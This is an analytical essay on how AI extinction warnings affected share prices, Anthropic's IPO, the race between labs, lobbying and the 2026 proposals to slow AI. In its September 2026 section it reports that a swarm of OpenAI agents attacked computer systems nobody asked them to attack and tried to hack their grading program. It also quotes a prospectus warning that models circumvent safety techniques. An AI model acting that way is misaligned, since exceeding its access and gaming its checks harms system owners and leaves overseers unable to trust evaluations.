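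The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48% that Monday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The Chinese financial outlet Yicai (第一财经) gives Nvidia's fall more exactly as 3.36% in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). If we assume for illustration that Nvidia has a beta of 2, its expected return was −0.96% and its abnormal return was −2.4%. Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion the previous Friday, so the abnormal loss was roughly $126 billion. Its price often moves by much more. On 27 August, after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70%, its shares rose 8.74% and its market value grew by $441.5 billion.

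Nvidia's shares were also falling before Amodei published anything. They lost 8.32% over the five trading days that ended on 14 September, so they had lost about 5% in the first four. AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) attributes the longer slide to worries that AI shares had become too expensive. But those four days began on 8 September, when Coxon posted his warning, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says the warning "reverberated" on Wall Street. Part of the earlier fall may therefore have been a reaction to talk of extinction. An event study is less reliable here because the news came out over a week rather than all at once.

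Investors had other worries that Monday. Brent crude settled above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. Higher rates hurt companies most when their profits lie far in the future. Comparing Nvidia with the index removes only part of this effect, since chip shares may be more sensitive to interest rates than most others. SoftBank's shareholders had another reason to sell, because Altman had just said OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

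The gains and losses suggest that investors were mainly thinking about spending on chips. If they had feared extinction, they would have had little reason to prefer Microsoft to Nvidia. AP reports that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and Xinhua reports that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies would stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". They would keep collecting revenue while spending less, and Nvidia would lose orders. Emmanuel Cau of Barclays likewise said that investors were asking whether capital spending would fall.

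Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected companies such as Meta to use a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. That would also explain why Meta's shares rose, even if no investor expected spending on chips to fall. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no lab had announced it would stop training models.

The September fall gives some support to PauseAI's view that warnings are bad for business. Amodei's essay made limits more likely, and he could impose some of them himself. But the essay combined a warning with a proposal to slow down, so the fall doesn't show what a warning alone would have done. It also doesn't show the effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither was publicly traded.

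Academic research has not filled this gap. The closest study is Shen (2026), *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, which sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discuss. Shen built a daily news index for each of four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to surprises in each index. If investors want compensation for bearing a risk, the shares most exposed to it should earn higher returns on average.

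Only the misinformation index reliably showed this pattern. Buying the most exposed shares and selling the least exposed ones earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard models of share returns predict. But this result may have little to do with misinformation. The index peaked around news about regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen thinks it measures how clear AI policy is. That fits what happened in September, when investors seemed to care more about possible limits on AI than about the danger itself. The articles did not yield a usable index for the safety and failures of AI systems, the category closest to extinction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses event studies, but it examines how investors view open and closed models. No study appears to have isolated the effect of extinction warnings on investment in AI.

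### Anthropic sells its shares

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risk factors, the things that could harm investors, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts this section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The section warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The prospectus also lists public backlash as a business risk, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*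 had said it would.

The warning's presence is weak evidence of either marketing or candor, because Anthropic would have had to include it whether it expected the warning to attract buyers or put them off. American law requires companies to disclose the important risks to their business. If a company leaves one out and the harm occurs, its shareholders can sue. They are much less likely to sue over a warning that proved unnecessary, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Nolan reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the company could hardly omit the subject.

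According to The State of AI, a publication about the industry, existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to describe it in a document that its directors signed. The prospectus's key sentence, printed in full in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), says that people inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns about what AI could do without appropriate safeguards, but it doesn't give the company's own view. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had stated the fear outright, as one that he and his colleagues shared.

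In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger of extinction seriously, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down, because Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If Anthropic and its bankers had thought that fear of extinction sold shares, they would have had good reason to describe the danger more vividly in the filing. Their restraint counts against the claim that the warnings are a pitch to investors, at least to the cautious institutions that buy shares in large public offerings. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes a different objection, that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

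Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. American share indexes reached seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

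These figures show that extinction warnings did not prevent a company from holding the largest share sale in history, but they do not show that the warnings helped. Compton attributes the high price to demand for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and for its programming tool Claude Code. Banks usually set the price of new shares a little low, so a first-day gain of 17% is ordinary, and anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The warnings were also already well known by November. To tell whether they raised or lowered the price, we would need to know what investors would have paid for the same company if its leaders had never mentioned extinction. They might have paid more. In June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders'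 interests against the good of humanity.

On the eve of the sale, Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, accused Anthropic's leaders of wearing "two faces" (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He says they warn publicly that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, could lead to human extinction within a decade, while privately pursuing it as fast as they can and boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, joined the wider protest against Anthropic's safety branding (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

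Tegmark has good evidence that self-improvement was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. His institute points to a leaked 2023 presentation in which the company promised them a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That year Anthropic also warned publicly that using AI for AI research could speed up catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus independently, concludes that self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

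The charge of secrecy is weaker, at least for 2026, because the prospectus is public and also presents self-improvement as a danger. Nolan quotes its warning that because Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, a badly aligned model could undermine that work. Investors and the public could therefore read both the boast and the warning in the same place. The two are consistent, since a machine that can improve itself might be both extremely profitable and extremely dangerous. Tegmark has shown that Anthropic asked investors to pay for something it considers dangerous. That is a serious complaint about its conduct, but it is different from the complaint that fear persuaded investors to buy. Anthropic could tell investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code, and that figure would have impressed them even if nobody had warned of extinction.

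## What the warnings did to AI companies and the race

The critics' best evidence is that fear of dangerous AI helped to create the labs that now lead the field, years before ChatGPT. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the opposite, but the history mostly supports Altman's account.

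### Safer hands first

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder alarmed by Yudkowsky's writing, also invested. Legg said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Elon Musk invested too, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than earn a return.

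OpenAI's origins are even clearer. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman wrote that a superhuman machine could kill us without hating us, much as we wash our hands without wishing bacteria ill. It might do so just to get resources that people were using. *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) called for regulation that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

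Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he believed a careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry, because rivals would copy its safety methods to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

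All these founders reasoned in roughly the same way. They believed that somebody would build the technology soon whatever they did, that the first to build it would have great influence over what happened next, and that they were more careful than whoever would otherwise get there first. They concluded that they should build it quickly. But several groups can believe this about themselves at once, and each new lab gives the others more reason to think that somebody will build it anyway.

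An example with invented numbers shows how the race follows. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it works slowly and a 15% chance if it hurries. It thinks its rival is twice as dangerous, at 10% and 30%. A lab that hurries beats one that doesn't, and if both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| Chance of catastrophe, as one lab sees it | Rival works slowly | Rival hurries |
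|---|---|---|
| This lab works slowly | 7.5% | 30% |
| This lab hurries | 15% | 22.5% |

The lab prefers to work slowly if its rival does and to hurry if its rival hurries. With these figures, it should hurry whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to hurry. The rival, which considers itself the careful one, makes the same calculation. Both can end up accepting a 22.5% risk, though both would have preferred 7.5%.

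In this account, sincere belief causes the race, and nobody has to exaggerate or want publicity. That is why evidence that the founders are sincere doesn't answer the critics here. But this kind of race can also end if each lab can check that the others have slowed down. A lab that mainly wants the profits of finishing first would hurry even if its rival were certain to go slowly.

The argument for safer hands had an obvious weakness from the start, because it matters much less who owns a superhuman AI if nobody knows how to control it. When an interviewer asked in 2015 whether sharing powerful AI might help a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad one. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that this discussion treated a superhuman intelligence as something people would "use", like a microwave. OpenAI's leaders still thought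 in 2023 that the world could hardly prevent superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime and concluded, "So we have to get it right."

It is hard to say how much sooner AI arrived because of the warnings. Hassabis and Legg wanted to build general AI anyway, and the success of neural networks after 2012 would have attracted money without Yudkowsky's help. But OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google, and its release of ChatGPT made Google hurry to respond. Musk similarly added to the race in March 2023, when he signed the pause letter and incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

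### From companies to countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, applied the same reasoning to countries in his long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He wrote that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027, that such systems would soon produce superintelligence, and that nobody yet knew how to control it reliably. He wanted the United States to secure its labs against Chinese spies, build enormous computing clusters and eventually run a government project. He did not call for anyone to stop, but argued that a comfortable lead over China would give Americans time to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

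The argument's weak point is that China can read the essay too. A lead gives a country time only if its rival doesn't speed up in response, and a public call for a national project invites the rival to do that. The critics' charge about racing fits well here, because the same essay describes the danger and tells the country to hurry.

Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essay, which managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. This is about as close as anyone has come to turning a warning into an investment pitch. But the pitch was based on a forecast that AI would need vast amounts of chips and power, which an investor could believe without fearing human extinction.

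### What the companies asked lawmakers for

Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, even though the bill offered a good opportunity to any lab that was using fear to obtain rules that would keep out competitors. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. It would mostly have exempted start-ups with less money. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

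OpenAI's requests to governments changed the most. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing models would be "disastrous". He had been telling different people different things in Europe from the beginning. Three weeks after he signed the CAIS statement, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act and had told officials in 2022, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". When the EU later wrote a voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it and Meta refused.

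Political spending, like the lobbying, has mostly opposed regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who had signed OpenAI's 2023 call for an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The industry could also influence policy outside elections. In May 2026 Donald Trump was due to sign an order giving the government 90 days to review advanced models before release, but he delayed it after companies and the investor David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In the version he signed in June, the government asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs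 business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

This record is evidence against the theory that the whole industry warned of extinction to get itself regulated. It fits better with the other theory, that companies preferred talk of distant dangers to laws about present ones, though Meta and Nvidia fought regulation without warning of distant dangers. Regulatory capture is a charge made mainly against Anthropic.

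When Sacks made this accusation in October 2025, he blamed Anthropic for a flood of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that SB 53, the narrower California law that Anthropic had supported after SB 1047 failed, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to Sacks, because a law can hardly protect Anthropic from small competitors if it exempts them from its main duties.

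That answer is weaker against Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is about competitors of Anthropic's own size. Dave Karpf, who has spent years studying the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei believes what he says. He objects that Amodei asks the government to impose on everyone the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, so the rules cost its rivals more. He also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A company that sincerely thinks its practices are safest would want others to adopt them, so we can't tell from the overlap alone whether this is regulatory capture. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would cost it money or make it lose its lead.

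### September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), looked like such a test. He gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

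He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

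Evaluators matter most if fear drives the race, because they could give each lab some assurance that its rivals were keeping their word. Karpf doubts they would stay independent. He asks who would pay them, and expects that people who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the salary would end up applying for jobs there. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen auditing Enron, and notes that bank supervisors, Amodei's own example, have legal authority. Amodei's essay also gives Karpf some support on the question of cost, since it says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Limiting how fast every lab may improve would tend to keep the leader ahead, whereas capping how capable models may become would let the others catch up.

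Altman endorsed the idea the same day and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". These competitors were praising a plan from the company that was beating them, which counts a little against the view that the plan was simply a trick to keep Anthropic ahead. However, Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, called the united front "self-serving" and suggested that danger was good hype before a share sale and a slowdown a good excuse for weaker growth.

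On Monday, as investors sold chip shares, Trump called Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, the president described the growing concern about AI as a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China. He also wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day, Huang told another audience that companies should "run as fast as you can" and hold back products until they were safe. Huang has a clear interest in the race continuing, because Nvidia sells chips to everyone in it.

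Two weeks later, Trump got both sides to sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as three instructions: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

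The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. So the industry as a whole has promised something weaker than Amodei's evaluators. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and coordination with China has gone no further than a hotline for reporting incidents.

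### Warnings or incidents?

The accord seems to have been a response to AI safety failures more than to the warnings, although it came three weeks after Coxon's resignation made extinction front-page news. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of such failures so far. Altman called the hacking by OpenAI's agents a "wake-up call", and Amodei names it as one of his two reasons but does not name Coxon.

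The year 2023 offers a rough comparison with 2026. It had many extinction warnings, from more famous people, but no comparable incident. The companies made voluntary promises to the White House, and nobody paused. In 2026, with both warnings and incidents, three leading labs endorsed slowing down and outside evaluators began work at Anthropic. This suggests that the incidents had an effect that the warnings alone did not. It doesn't prove it, because the models had also become far more capable, which Amodei says is why he changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study the models' dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

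The warnings probably affected how people understood the incidents. A few agents broke into the wrong computers and did little damage, which could have been seen as an ordinary security failure. People who had heard for years that AI might escape human control were more likely to see it as a small example of something worse. If so, the warnings that had helped to create labs that needed oversight also helped to produce a modest amount of it in 2026.

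### Has anything slowed?

The best public measure of the pace is the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

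That is evidence of a sharp acceleration before September, and it supports the first of Amodei's reasons for worry. It doesn't show much about whether anyone slowed down afterwards, because a large training run takes perhaps three or four months, so a decision made in September would barely show by November. The acceleration may also be partly due to OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research progress at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

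OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to use the measure to set common limits. Each lab would promise not to pass a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve, also falling over time, and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Labs held to a limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems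 of its own, or use the wait to invent better training methods.

By early December the labs were still discussing what a speed limit should measure. Amodei's November essay called for a legal limit but repeated that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first. Outsiders can't yet check the pace for themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.
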